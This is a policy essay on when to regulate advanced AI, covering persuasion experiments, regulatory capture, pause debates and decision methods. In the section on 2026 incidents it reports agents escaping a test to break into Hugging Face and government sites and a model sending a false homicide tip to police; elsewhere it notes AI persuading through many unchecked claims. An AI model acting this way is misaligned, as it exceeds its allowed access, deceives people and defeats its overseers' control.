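In the first experiment, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and then rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated to politics. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could earn bonuses of up to £1,000. In the second experiment, 43 of them returned after practicing against the AI that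 had beaten them and seeing what it would have said in their place. The third experiment used professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm.

| Human persuaders | Number | Shift in opinion they achieved, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
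| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised money for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average gift by about 7 pence and a conversation with AI by about 21 pence.

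The AI systems seem to have won mainly by giving more information. They answered in under a second with nearly 300 words, while a debater took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI systems to human speed and message length, they tied with the coached debaters. The number of factual claims predicted a conversation's persuasiveness better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants could hardly tell which claims were false.

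Most of the effect didn't last. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. Neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new request for donations about four and a half months after the first.

An effect that fades in months could still decide a referendum or an election if a campaign reached voters in the last few weeks. But reaching them is difficult. Participants in the experiments were paid to take part and talked for about 14 minutes on average, while a voter can simply delete an unwanted political message. The experiments also tested members of the public rather than legislators or regulators, who hear from many sides and have staff to check claims.

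Hackenburg and colleagues raise the possibility that, even if every campaign can use the best models, the companies that build them could decide which positions the models can be used to argue for. In a dispute about AI regulation, those companies would be supplying both sides' models while having a large stake in the result. But cheap persuasion could also help small charities and activists who can't afford professional campaigners.

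There is little sign so far that AI companies have won the public over. Hundreds of millions of people use chatbots every week, yet American voters became more worried about AI during 2026.

### Would a block by AI companies last longer?

AI could make a block last longer than the tobacco companies' did, because it could remove the people who ended earlier blocks. A firm that replaces its staff with AI systems has fewer employees who might copy documents or threaten to quit. If every large industry comes to depend on the same few AI suppliers, none may oppose them the way carmakers opposed lead. An industry could also change a great deal in the 12 years Congress took to regulate derivatives.

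But most of those people still have their power. OpenAI's employees cost Leading the Future $25 million in a single dispute. Courts and state attorneys general can act against a company without permission from Congress. Advanced AI also depends on data centers that use a lot of land and electricity, so a city council can obstruct it in a way it never could with derivatives trading. A permanent block is possible, but the conditions for it are not in place yet, and nobody can say with confidence when they would be.

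### Ball's case for waiting

Dean Ball argued in a 2024 essay for Hyperdimensional that waiting would be fatal only if three conditions all held. Models would have to go from nearly harmless to able to cause a catastrophe, such as $500 million in damage, they would have to be outside anyone's control, and policymakers would have to stay indifferent for the 6 to 18 months in which this happened. He found the first condition the most believable, because a model that becomes good enough to help with cyberattacks might quickly become able to help with very damaging ones. The second could come about in four ways. The first model this dangerous might be openly released from the start, or its developer might keep it private but control it badly. An open developer such as Meta might knowingly release an equally dangerous model soon afterwards, or a malicious group or state might build its own.

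Ball considered the two kinds of open release unlikely, because companies with investors and a reputation to protect would have to be reckless to attempt one. Private developers could watch for misuse and cut off customers. A hostile country could perhaps build a dangerous model, but a lawsuit from California wouldn't deter it, so a state law wouldn't help. On the third condition, he expected clear evidence of danger to produce a better law, probably a federal one.

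The argument is strongest for sudden, visible dangers. Ball concedes that the US government has handled "big, slow-moving crises" badly, and gives the federal debt, immigration and military readiness as examples. The process that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also be slow, and might look like prosperity for much of that time. Ball's comparison with the pandemic gives no reason to expect the government to handle that kind of problem well.

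Salib wrote his "bird in the hand" article in reply to people who accept that AI could cause disasters but oppose the actual bills. Ball is one of them, although Salib doesn't discuss the timing essay by name. He thinks these critics overlook how well SB 1047 and the RAISE Act meet the critics' own standards. Both bills applied only to developers with very large training budgets, let those developers choose their own safeguards, and ruled out lawsuits by private parties. A critic who wants to wait for a better law should be able to describe it and explain why Congress would pass it.

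Salib didn't believe Congress would pass an AI safety law. President Trump had revoked the 2023 executive order on AI, and Vice President Vance had told a summit in February 2025 that the AI future wouldn't be won by "hand-wringing about safety". When Salib wrote, the House had passed the ten-year moratorium on state AI laws and the Senate had not yet rejected it. A state that rejected its own bill would therefore probably have no AI safety law for years.

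Ball and Salib thus disagree about whether evidence of danger would lead the federal government to act, and the events of 2026 partly test this.

### The response to the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* lists further escapes by OpenAI agents, some of which hacked government websites, and attempts by Anthropic's models to get into government sites. One Anthropic model sent a false homicide tip to law enforcement in Philadelphia.

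None of this was a catastrophe of the kind that SB 1047 covered. But it affects Ball's second condition, because private developers had failed to control their own systems. Ball had thought such a failure unlikely because these companies can monitor their customers. In the Hugging Face case, the agents were taking part in OpenAI's own test, so there was no malicious customer to catch.

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on controls and audits for advanced models. An executive order of the same day told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" but put no duties on private parties, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Voluntary commitments like those in the accord can still influence what people consider reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. The vice president praised the administration's preference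 for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*.

The accord now has some deadlines. After a meeting on December 3, the White House said that the companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Congress could hardly have acted that fast. But the government cannot penalize a company that misses a date or leaves the accord.

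The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has legal power to enforce consumer protection law. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about the incidents and the companies' safeguards and marketing. This fits Rinehart's point that existing laws already cover some of what AI companies do. But the FTC can act only on conduct that its existing powers cover, and a subpoena can make a company provide information but not make its models safer. The investigation also may not have been a response to the incidents, since Axios (2026) reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack.

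In July the same agency had sought comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as preempted. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes that proposal and other federal moves against the states. By then Colorado had replaced its AI Act with a weaker law before any court ruled on the lawsuits that Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department had brought against the act, which suggests that a lawsuit can help weaken a safeguard without winning in court.

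Other states were adding duties, but many of their laws or bills predate the summer, so the incidents can't have prompted those. In Utah, a Republican lawmaker withdrew a bill on safety protocols and incident reports earlier in 2026 and plans to reintroduce it. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection law, though it isn't clear that the agents' behavior was the reason.

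Congress has produced many AI proposals but, as of early December, had passed no comprehensive AI law. The most relevant proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in the House in July. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the bill would require audits and incident reports. It would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, which is close to the emergency power Ball expected the government to use. The original bill would also have stopped states from adding certain duties. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws survive, but her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety.

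Ball was right that officials wouldn't be indifferent, and the 6 to 18 months he allowed have not passed. But he also expected evidence of danger to lead to better law, and five months after the Hugging Face attack, the main federal response still depends on the companies' consent. Salib's forecast has been more accurate so far. The RAISE Act, which he wanted New York to accept despite its faults, takes effect on January 1, 2027. No federal equivalent will exist by then, so New York would still be waiting if it had held out for a better federal law.

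Neither result is evidence of a permanent block. Some AI executives and employees have called for the government to step in. The main obstacles in Washington are a president who prefers voluntary agreements and a Senate in which 41 members can stop a bill. Both could stop other kinds of legislation just as easily, and both can change through elections. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a federal safeguard might have to wait a little over two years even if most of the new Congress wants one. That is short compared with the delay over tobacco, but by Salib's account, language models took only about twice that long to go from curiosities to elite programmers.

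## Can an early rule cause lasting harm of its own?

The common argument assumes that a captured rule stops doing harm once a legislature repeals it, even if repeal takes decades. Some critics fear that an early rule could do damage that repeal would not undo. It might make a few companies too powerful to regulate, make AI less safe, turn into a permanent ban, or waste the political attention needed for a better law. If any of these harms is permanent, legislators who act early take the same kind of risk as those who wait.

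### From a captured rule to a blocking point

A captured rule could create the entrenched opposition to safeguards that early action is meant to prevent. Suppose a licensing law makes it so expensive to build advanced AI that smaller developers close or sell. A few companies end up with most of the capability and grow rich and influential. They use their influence to keep the licensing law, and later to stop any safeguard that would cost them money.

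The evidence that capture leads to concentration comes mainly from other industries, such as the airlines under the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). According to *Law Proofing the Future*, legislators who feared a new technology, from the printing press to ChatGPT, have repeatedly passed laws that protect incumbents. It is harder to say how much a rule would add to concentration in AI, because training the largest models already costs more than most companies can afford and the main state laws exempt small developers.

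Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, doubts that national regulation has to concentrate power. In an essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, he notes that the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any. An AI agency could work the same way. Each company would submit a safety case, a documented argument that its next model is safe enough, but would otherwise keep its secrets and compete as before. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger jets, though the cost of designing one would probably keep the number of manufacturers small even without certification.

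The claim that concentration gives an industry political power has mixed support. A handful of companies can agree on what to lobby for more easily than hundreds can, and each gets a larger share of the benefit. A rule that drives out small developers also removes some of the people who would campaign for its repeal. But concentration improves only one of Callander's four factors, money. An industry of three companies employs fewer voters in fewer places, and the public is unlikely to feel much sympathy for it.

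Such companies cannot always prevent repeal. Congress ended the airlines' protection even though there were only about a dozen trunk carriers. But AI companies might one day be able to offer to do a government's work for it or persuade millions of voters in conversation, which airlines could not do. That power would come from AI itself, with or without a captured rule. The rule would matter only by concentrating the technology in fewer companies. For example, if companies had a 20% chance of permanently blocking safeguards without the rule and a 25% chance with it, the rule would add five percentage points to the risk. Nobody has estimated the real difference.

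A license could even work against its holders, since a government that can grant one can also attach conditions or refuse to renew it. A captured agency wouldn't use that power, but a new administration might.

Carlsmith is more worried about international rules. A national agency can examine a company's secrets without passing them on to rivals. If an international body had Chinese inspectors, the United States would expect its algorithms to reach China. Countries might solve this by merging their work into one project, or one country might gain enough military dominance to impose limits on the others. In both cases, whoever decided which AI systems were allowed would also control the most powerful ones. Such a rule could create a blocking point directly, without anyone lobbying for it. Carlsmith adds that unrestrained AI development could also concentrate power, and that slowing it might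 give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances.

### When a weak safety rule makes AI less safe

Even a rule that no company has captured can do harm if it is too weak. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) use a mathematical game to show how a minimum safety standard can make a product less safe.

The game's two players are a generalist, which builds a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist, which adapts it for a particular use, such as health care or legal work. Each can spend money on the model's performance and on its safety. The regulator first announces a safety floor for one or both. The generalist then chooses how far to develop the model, and the specialist can improve it further but can't make it worse. They share the revenue from the finished product. If either decides it isn't worth taking part, neither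 earns anything.

In the simplest version, the two players' profits are

U_G = δ(α₁ + β₁) − α₀² − β₀²

U_D = (1 − δ)(α₁ + β₁) − (α₁ − α₀)² − (β₁ − β₀)²

Here α is performance and β is safety. The subscript 0 marks the level the generalist reaches, and 1 marks that of the finished product. The generalist receives a share δ of the revenue, set to one half in this example. The squared terms are costs, so each further improvement costs more than the last.

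With no regulation, the generalist brings safety up to 0.25 and the specialist adds another 0.25, so the finished product has a safety level of 0.5. Each stops there because extra safety would cost it more than its half of the extra revenue.

Now suppose the regulator bars the specialist from selling a product with a safety level below 0.4. The product is already safer than that, but the generalist can now stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone. Stopping loses the generalist 0.05 in revenue and saves it about 0.06 in costs, so it stops. The specialist does the minimum, and the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4.

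The same equations give the results of other rules. The profits here count only the revenue and costs that come from safety.

| Safety floor | Generalist's safety level | Finished product's safety level | Generalist's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.4 for the specialist only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.3 for the generalist only | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.185 | 0.213 |
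| 0.3 for the generalist, 0.6 for the specialist | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.210 | 0.210 |

In this example, a safety floor that applies only to the specialist backfires if it is set between 0.375 and 0.5. Below that range, the generalist would lose more revenue by cutting safety than it would save. Above it, the floor requires more safety than the market would have supplied, so the product improves, although the specialist pays for all the safety work.

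Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak floor for the specialist will backfire whenever the following condition holds for both players:

c_αβ < min{√(c_αα c_ββ), c_αα r_β / r_α, c_ββ r_α / r_β}

The terms c_αα and c_ββ measure how quickly the costs of performance and safety rise, and c_αβ measures how much investing in one raises the cost of the other. The terms r_α and r_β are the revenue that each brings in. When the condition holds, both companies would invest in performance and safety without regulation. A floor could not make things worse if the market supplied no safety.

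Their remedy is to set safety floors for both companies, slightly above what each would do without a rule. In the table's last row, the product is safer and both companies earn more than they would with no rule. Each would have spent more on safety if it could have relied on the other to do the same, and the law lets it do so. Rules can still backfire when the companies negotiate how to split revenue. Laufer and colleagues simulated 49,686 such games and found rules that backfired under each of the three bargaining methods they tried. They found none that backfired when the floor applied only to the generalist.

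Nobody has tested these predictions on real companies. The analysis mostly assumes one generalist and one specialist, so it leaves out competition, and it reduces safety to a single number. It also assumes that a specialist can't make a model less safe. However, Laufer and colleagues note that further training for a particular use sometimes weakens a model's safeguards, which would be a reason to regulate specialists too.

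In the game, a large developer could gain by lobbying for weak duties that fall on the businesses using its models, to the harm of those businesses. A captured AI rule might take this form. The developer would gain even more from the balanced rule in the last row, so its interests don't always conflict with the public's. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both regulate the developers of large models, the case where the game predicts no backfiring.

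### When a strict rule never ends

A very strict rule could become permanent because nobody can show that it is safe to lift. Barnett (2023), in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, put the chance of an indefinite pause at 10% to 50%. He meant legal restrictions with no fixed end date, though not necessarily permanent, that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years compared with leaving it almost unregulated. He defined advanced AI as systems that can do nearly all intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

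He sorted earlier moratoriums into some that governments or scientists soon lifted and others that became lasting bans.

| Moratorium | Barnett's category | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA research, 1974 | Short | Scientists resumed the work under safety guidelines |
| Some genetic screening, 2013 | Short | The FDA began to authorize some home tests in 2015 |
| Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, 2014 | Short | The US government lifted its funding pause in 2017 |
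| Nuclear tests above ground, 1958 | Lasting | A 1963 treaty banned them |
| Human cloning and editing of inherited genes | Lasting | Many countries still ban them |

The nuclear case is less clear than the table suggests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961, so the moratorium lasted less than three years, and the later treaty still allowed underground tests. Human cloning isn't a close parallel either, because a country that gives it up loses little money or military power.

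Barnett described three ways in which an AI pause could become indefinite. Governments might ban advanced AI outright out of fear. They might extend a pause they had meant to be temporary, as Germany did when a three-month moratorium after the 2011 Fukushima accident became part of a full exit from nuclear power. Or they might keep AI legal but regulate it so heavily that hardly anyone could build it. He compared this with nuclear power in the United States, where capacity has barely grown since 1990. The German example is weaker than it looks because Germany had already passed a nuclear phase-out in 2002 and had only recently postponed it.

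He thought governments would tend to extend a pause for several reasons. If people fear that an AI system might hide its intentions, its developer may be unable to prove it safe even after decades of research. Computers and algorithms would keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance very suddenly when it ended, and that risk would make governments more reluctant to end it. People who wanted to protect their jobs could also campaign to keep the pause.

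The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2026 that regulation would also keep expanding. He estimates that the cost of getting AI to answer a fixed set of hard questions has fallen about tenfold a year for four years. At that rate, something that costs $1 billion today would cost $1 million in three years. To keep controlling the same capability, a government would have to go from watching a few companies and specialized chips to watching a great many companies and ordinary computers. There is no clear boundary between AI and other software, so the regulator might end up supervising most computing. Hanson adds that agencies often expand their scope even when neither technology nor public opinion has changed.

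A rule covering only the most powerful systems of the day might avoid this, because it would stop covering older capabilities as the frontier advanced. Hanson replies that if the rule held the frontier back, more and more organizations would reach the frontier and need supervision. He thinks even a moderate regime would in effect require a world government.

A permanent ban also becomes harder to enforce as AI development requires less computing power. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of AI performance has halved about every eight months. If that continued, a secret project with 10% of the computing power of a leading developer that had paused could catch up in a little over two years. One with 1% would need about four and a half years. Carlsmith therefore thinks that a pause of a few years is feasible but that one lasting decades would be very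 hard to sustain. Barnett thought that maintaining a pause for more than a few decades would probably take a global police state, because any country that broke the agreement could become extremely rich.

Barnett saw this as a reason not to campaign for an indefinite pause, but it is also a reason to doubt that one would last. Commenters on his essay argued that competition would force governments to end a pause, and that people would rather end it than accept totalitarian rule. Barnett replied that he had never said a short pause was very likely to become indefinite. Government actions since then give little support to his higher figure. Governments have mostly loosened or postponed AI rules, and none of the new state laws resembles a ban.

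### Carlsmith's case for restraint

Carlsmith thinks that people who reject any slowdown have to say what they would do if AI became so dangerous that humanity could survive only by slowing down. He wants governments to build the "brakes" in advance, so that they can stop development if the evidence justifies it. A reply to Barnett's essay likewise warned that a stop button may be impossible to build later, a fear that motivates the case for acting early.

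Carlsmith also disputes that each country will race ahead whatever the others do. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if a country rushes to build a superintelligent AI first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. A country that expects its rival to rush may then want to rush too. But if the rival is going slowly, rushing would add 40 percentage points to the risk, and winning may not be worth that. Both countries could therefore hold back without a world government, provided they trust each other and agree about the danger.

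He also answers the problem of proving safety. Delay has dangers of its own, since about 0.75% of people die each year and he puts the risk of some other existential catastrophe, such as an engineered pandemic, at about 0.1% a year. Even if safe superintelligence could remove those risks, waiting another year would be worthwhile as long as it cut the danger from AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He expects delay to meet that test for at least a few years. A government that followed this reasoning would end a pause when further delay no longer reduced the danger enough, without waiting for a formal proof of safety. He also prefers approval in stages, with safety research continuing throughout, to a single pause. This answers one of Hanson's objections, that people can't learn to control a technology they have forbidden.

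But Carlsmith describes how governments should decide, while Barnett and Hanson predict how they will. A legislature afraid of AI might well write a law that demands proof. Carlsmith warns that some supporters of restraint already ask for standards that high.

He also fears that restraint could give authoritarian countries a lead that they would use to gain permanent military and economic dominance. This would be as hard to reverse as any harm that waiting might cause. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) responds to people who would drop safety rules for that reason. He accepts that AI development raises national security problems, but thinks that these problems call for stronger regulation and that a race without rules makes them worse.

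### When a law wastes attention or serves other ends

A legislature that has just passed an AI law may not want to return to the subject for years, so regulating the wrong thing can do lasting harm. In *A Moving Target*, a July 2025 essay, Leicht argued that nobody yet knew enough about advanced AI to regulate it comprehensively. The EU's AI Act began with rules for particular uses of AI. Drafters later added duties for general-purpose models, partly based on how much computing power went into training them. Developers soon found they could also improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer after training, which such thresholds don't measure well. SB 1047 also relied on computing thresholds, and Leicht thought the leading models would already have been hard to classify under it. He worried that a broad law passed too soon could "calcify misguided barriers and spend valuable political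 capital".

Leicht still opposed the moratorium on state laws, because governments might suddenly need to act. He supports duties such as reporting and whistleblower protection, which would be useful whatever form AI takes. But he thinks small measures are hard to campaign for, because a politician who hears that AI is the greatest danger in history will want a solution that matches the problem.

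The record since SB 1047 suggests that political attention can recover. After the veto, California passed SB 53 through what Project Liberty's *From veto to victory* describes as a year-long effort to bring lawmakers, technology leaders and safety advocates together. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) thought the opening created by ChatGPT was too small for what safety groups wanted. He later judged, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, that public hostility to AI had made the politics more favorable to regulation than during the SB 1047 fight. But these are mostly cases of attention returning after a bill failed, so they are weaker evidence about whether it returns after a bad law passes.

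An early rule could also turn one political party against AI safety in general. A commenter on *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now* claimed that the Biden administration's AI measures were enough to create lasting Republican opposition, but another reader doubted it would last. Republican support for the FRONTIER Act and the House caucus on AI safety suggests that the damage wasn't permanent.

Tabarrok (2024) argues in *AI Regulation is Unsafe* that even advocates who get the law they asked for may regret it, because politicians have little reason to care about risks to foreigners or future generations but good reason to please organized groups and compete with rival countries. At a 2023 Senate hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal read out a warning by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that superhuman AI threatened humanity's existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs.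 Later bills also show that AI regulation can serve many causes. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reports that Senator Josh Hawley has proposed banning AI training on copyrighted work without permission, and banning driverless cars to protect unionized truck drivers.

Tabarrok's main example is the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), a 1970 US law that requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Environmentalists fought for such laws, but NEPA now gets in the way of clean energy. He writes that it has exemptions for oil and gas but not for solar or wind farms, and that its paperwork hurts Terraform Industries, a clean fuel start-up, much more than Shell. Congress made its first major changes to the act in 2023, 53 years after it took effect. That is slightly longer than the 5 to 50 years a captured AI rule might take to undo.

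Readers of the essay replied that one bad example doesn't show what to expect from AI law, and that Tabarrok would have to explain why NEPA is a better guide than the Clean Air Act or the ban on leaded gasoline. They also argued that other groups will push for harmful AI rules whatever safety advocates do, so if the advocates stay out of politics, the laws that pass may leave out their best ideas. Tabarrok accepted part of this but maintained that public fear of AI can help bad proposals as well as good ones.

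### Which of these harms would be permanent?

A weak safety floor does its damage while it is in force. If a legislature raised the floor or extended it to the generalist, companies would have a reason to make their next model safer, and specialists would probably support the change. Laws that serve the wrong ends can last for half a century, as NEPA shows, but legislatures eventually amend them. These mistakes are harmful but not permanent, unless a disaster that a better rule would have prevented happens first.

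An early mistake could be as permanent as a late one in two main situations. A captured rule might give companies the power they need to block all later safeguards, or an international regime might become strong enough to keep a ban or a monopoly in place for generations. Neither is likely to follow from an ordinary statute. The greatest danger comes from rules that limit the number of developers, give one project control of all advanced AI, or forbid development until somebody proves it is safe. A duty to publish safety plans or report incidents does none of these things.

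## How should one choose between the two mistakes?

Judges in antitrust cases, which deal with monopolies and unfair limits on competition, face a similar choice. A court can condemn a business practice that helps consumers, or it can allow one that harms them. Easterbrook (1984), in *Limits of Antitrust*, advised courts to prefer the mistake that corrects itself, which he thought was usually wrongly allowing a practice.

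If a court wrongly lets a monopoly continue, the monopoly's high prices will eventually attract competitors. But a court that wrongly condemns a useful practice may force firms everywhere to give it up, because other courts will follow the precedent. Easterbrook worried most about the Supreme Court, since no higher court can correct its mistakes. He conceded that competition might take a long time to wear down a monopoly and that society would lose in the meantime, but he still expected markets to correct a wrongly tolerated monopoly faster than courts would correct a wrong precedent.

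The common argument about AI has the same form as Easterbrook's, but it treats leniency rather than strictness as the mistake that lasts. The view that overly strict AI rules are harder to undo is closer to his.

| Argument | Mistake that is supposed to be correctable | Mistake that is supposed to last |
|---|---|---|
| Easterbrook on antitrust | Leniency, because high prices attract competitors | Condemnation, because bad precedents are hard to remove |
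| Common argument on AI | A captured rule, because a legislature can reform it | Delay, because AI-empowered actors will block safeguards |
| Opposite view on AI | Delay, because governments can act once they see a danger | An early rule, because statutes are hard to repeal |

### Baker's reply to Easterbrook

Each of these arguments depends on a factual claim about which mistake lasts longer. Baker (2015), in *Taking the Error Out of "Error Cost" Analysis*, accepts Easterbrook's method but thinks he got the facts wrong. The method is to add up the costs of wrongful condemnation, wrongful leniency and running the legal system, and choose the rule with the lowest total. Baker calls the method a neutral tool that conservatives have combined with mistaken assumptions about markets and courts.

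Monopoly power often lasts a long time. Baker cites a study of 81 international cartels, groups of firms that agree not to compete, which lasted more than eight years on average. More than a quarter lasted at least ten years. Antitrust authorities ended 80% of the cartels, so many would have lasted longer if left to the market. Companies such as General Motors, IBM and Kodak kept their dominant positions for decades.

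Bad precedents can disappear about as quickly. The Supreme Court implicitly overruled one after seven years and explicitly overruled another after ten. Congress can also override the Court's reading of a statute, as it did 275 times between 1967 and 2011, and lower courts can narrow a precedent they dislike. Two precedents are a small sample, and Baker acknowledges that a third, from 1911, lasted nearly a century, although the Court soon made a large exception to it. His evidence shows that Easterbrook couldn't just assume courts are slower than markets, though it doesn't show that markets are slower in general.

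Baker also explains why a market may never correct a mistake. A dominant firm can use its power to keep out the competitors who would have weakened it. Microsoft protected Windows by excluding rival web browsers and the Java programming language, which might have made it easier for people to switch to other operating systems. The common argument includes a similar claim about AI companies.

Lenient rulings can become precedent that is hard to reverse, too. For about a decade, lower courts mostly allowed makers of brand-name drugs to pay generic rivals to stay off the market, until the Supreme Court intervened in 2013. The Federal Trade Commission estimated that such deals cost consumers about $3.5 billion a year.

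In AI policy too, the historical record doesn't clearly show which mistake is harder to undo. A captured rule might take 5 to 50 years to undo, and earlier industries delayed safeguards for 12 to 48 years. Choosing between the mistakes also requires knowing how likely each is and how much harm it does while it lasts.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A captured rule costs the public 1 unit a year, where a unit can stand for any fixed amount of money. An early rule has a 50% chance of turning out to be captured. In any year, there is a 5% chance that the legislature will repeal it, so it lasts 20 years on average. The expected cost of acting early is

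0.5 × 1 ÷ 0.05 = 10 units.

There is a 10% chance that society will turn out to need a safeguard, and a 30% chance that waiting will let AI-empowered actors block it. If both happen, society suffers a permanent loss, L. An early rule would prevent 80% of that loss, so the expected saving from acting early is

0.1 × 0.3 × 0.8 × L = 0.024L.

The break-even loss is the value of L at which acting early and waiting have the same expected cost. Here it is 10 ÷ 0.024, or about 417 units. The legislature should act early if the permanent loss would be larger than that and wait if it would be smaller.

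If the chance of repeal were only 1% a year, a captured rule would last 100 years on average and have an expected cost of 50 units. The break-even loss would rise to about 2,083. Average lifespans of 5 and 50 years, the ends of the historical range, would give break-even losses of about 104 and 1,042. So evidence about repeal can change the break-even loss by a factor of ten, even if estimates of AI's danger stay the same.

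The example leaves out discounting, any cost from sound rules, and any harm from waiting before the blocking point. It also assumes that an early rule works equally well whether or not companies have captured it. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

| Change to the example | Break-even loss, in units |
|---|---|
| No change | 417 |
| Chance of blocking is 10% instead of 30% | 1,250 |
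| Captured rules prevent none of the loss | 833 |
| Sound rules cost 0.2 units a year and last as long as captured ones | 500 |
| Waiting causes 2 units of expected harm before the blocking point | 333 |

The third row corresponds to what Carpenter and Moss call strong capture, in which the public would be better off without the rule. The weakening of reforms that Coffee describes would have a similar effect. If companies weakened an early safeguard until it prevented 40% of the loss instead of 80%, the break-even loss would double to 833.

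Discounting reduces the estimated harm from a captured rule, most of which lies in the future, but it also reduces the weight of a distant disaster. At 3% a year, the expected harm from acting early falls from 10 units to about 6. The break-even loss, measured at the time of the disaster, rises slightly to about 470 units for a disaster 20 years away, and is about 1,140 for one 50 years away.

The example also assumes that repeal is equally likely every year. Coate and Morris's model suggests that repeal becomes less likely as firms make investments that depend on a rule. If so, a captured rule that survived its first few years could last much longer than 20 years.

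### Break-even analysis of AI rules

Governments already use this kind of calculation when they can't estimate a rule's benefits. They work out how large or likely a harm would have to be to justify the rule, then ask whether the real figure is probably higher. For example, a rule that cost $500 million a year and could prevent a $100 billion disaster would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of that disaster by half a percentage point.

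In *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a Harvard Kennedy School working paper, Gibson and Tang (2025) consider break-even analysis as one way to assess AI rules. They think standard cost-benefit analysis doesn't suit these rules well, because the costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm the rules address could be close to existential. Break-even analysis can show how much of the uncertainty matters, though it doesn't remove it.

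In the worked example, a legislator may not know whether the chance of blocking is 20% or 40%. If L is 1,000 units, acting early breaks even when that chance is 12.5%, so both estimates favor acting early. With the lower repeal rate of 1% a year, the break-even chance rises to 62.5%, and both estimates favor waiting. The legislator would then do better to study how often legislatures repeal captured rules than to refine the estimate of blocking.

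Gibson and Tang favor erring on the side of caution. They also treat an AI rule as an investment with options to delay, expand, revise or abandon it, so they want governments to monitor how well a rule works and be willing to reopen decisions as evidence arrives. Capture threatens this part of their approach, because the firms that profit from a rule will try to stop the government from revising or abandoning it. In the example, the option to abandon the rule has shrunk to a 5% chance of repeal.

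### Choosing without probabilities

Many people would reject the example because nobody knows the chance of blocking. In 1951, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed a method that needs no probabilities, called minimax regret. For each possible outcome, a choice's regret is how much worse it would turn out than the best available choice. The decision-maker picks the choice whose largest possible regret is smallest.

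With L at 1,000 units, the regrets in the example are as follows.

| What turns out to be true | Regret from acting early | Regret from waiting |
|---|---|---|
| The early rule is captured and society never needed a safeguard | About 20 | 0 |
| Society needs a safeguard but can no longer pass one | 0 | 800 |

Waiting could lead to a regret of 800 units, because the legislature would lose 1,000 in the second outcome and an early rule would have reduced that loss to 200. Acting early risks a regret of only about 20, the loss from a captured rule that lasts 20 years. Minimax regret therefore favors acting early. A captured rule might last longer than average, but it would have to last 800 years for the two regrets to be equal.

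The answer changes if a captured rule could cause the permanent loss, for instance by concentrating AI in a few companies that then block every later safeguard. Acting early could then lead to a loss of 1,000 units that waiting would have avoided. The largest regret from acting early would be at least 1,000, compared with 800 from waiting, so minimax regret favors waiting.

This reversal would happen even if the new outcome had a one-in-a-million chance, because minimax regret ignores how likely each outcome is. Whoever draws up the list of outcomes can therefore decide the result, which is a serious weakness. The method is still useful for finding outcomes that an argument has left out, but not for judging how seriously to take them.

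### Sunstein's precautionary principles

The precautionary principle, in its most general form, holds that uncertainty about a risk is no excuse for doing nothing. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed two narrower versions. Under the one for irreversible harm, regulators who don't know how large or likely the harm is should pay for an "option" to prevent it later. In *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018), he restated this as paying a premium to freeze the status quo and stay flexible while people learn more.

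A government might follow this advice by registering advanced chips now, in case it needs to restrict them later. The cost of the registry would be the premium for keeping that choice open. The government could decide whether the premium is worth paying before it decides whether AI is dangerous.

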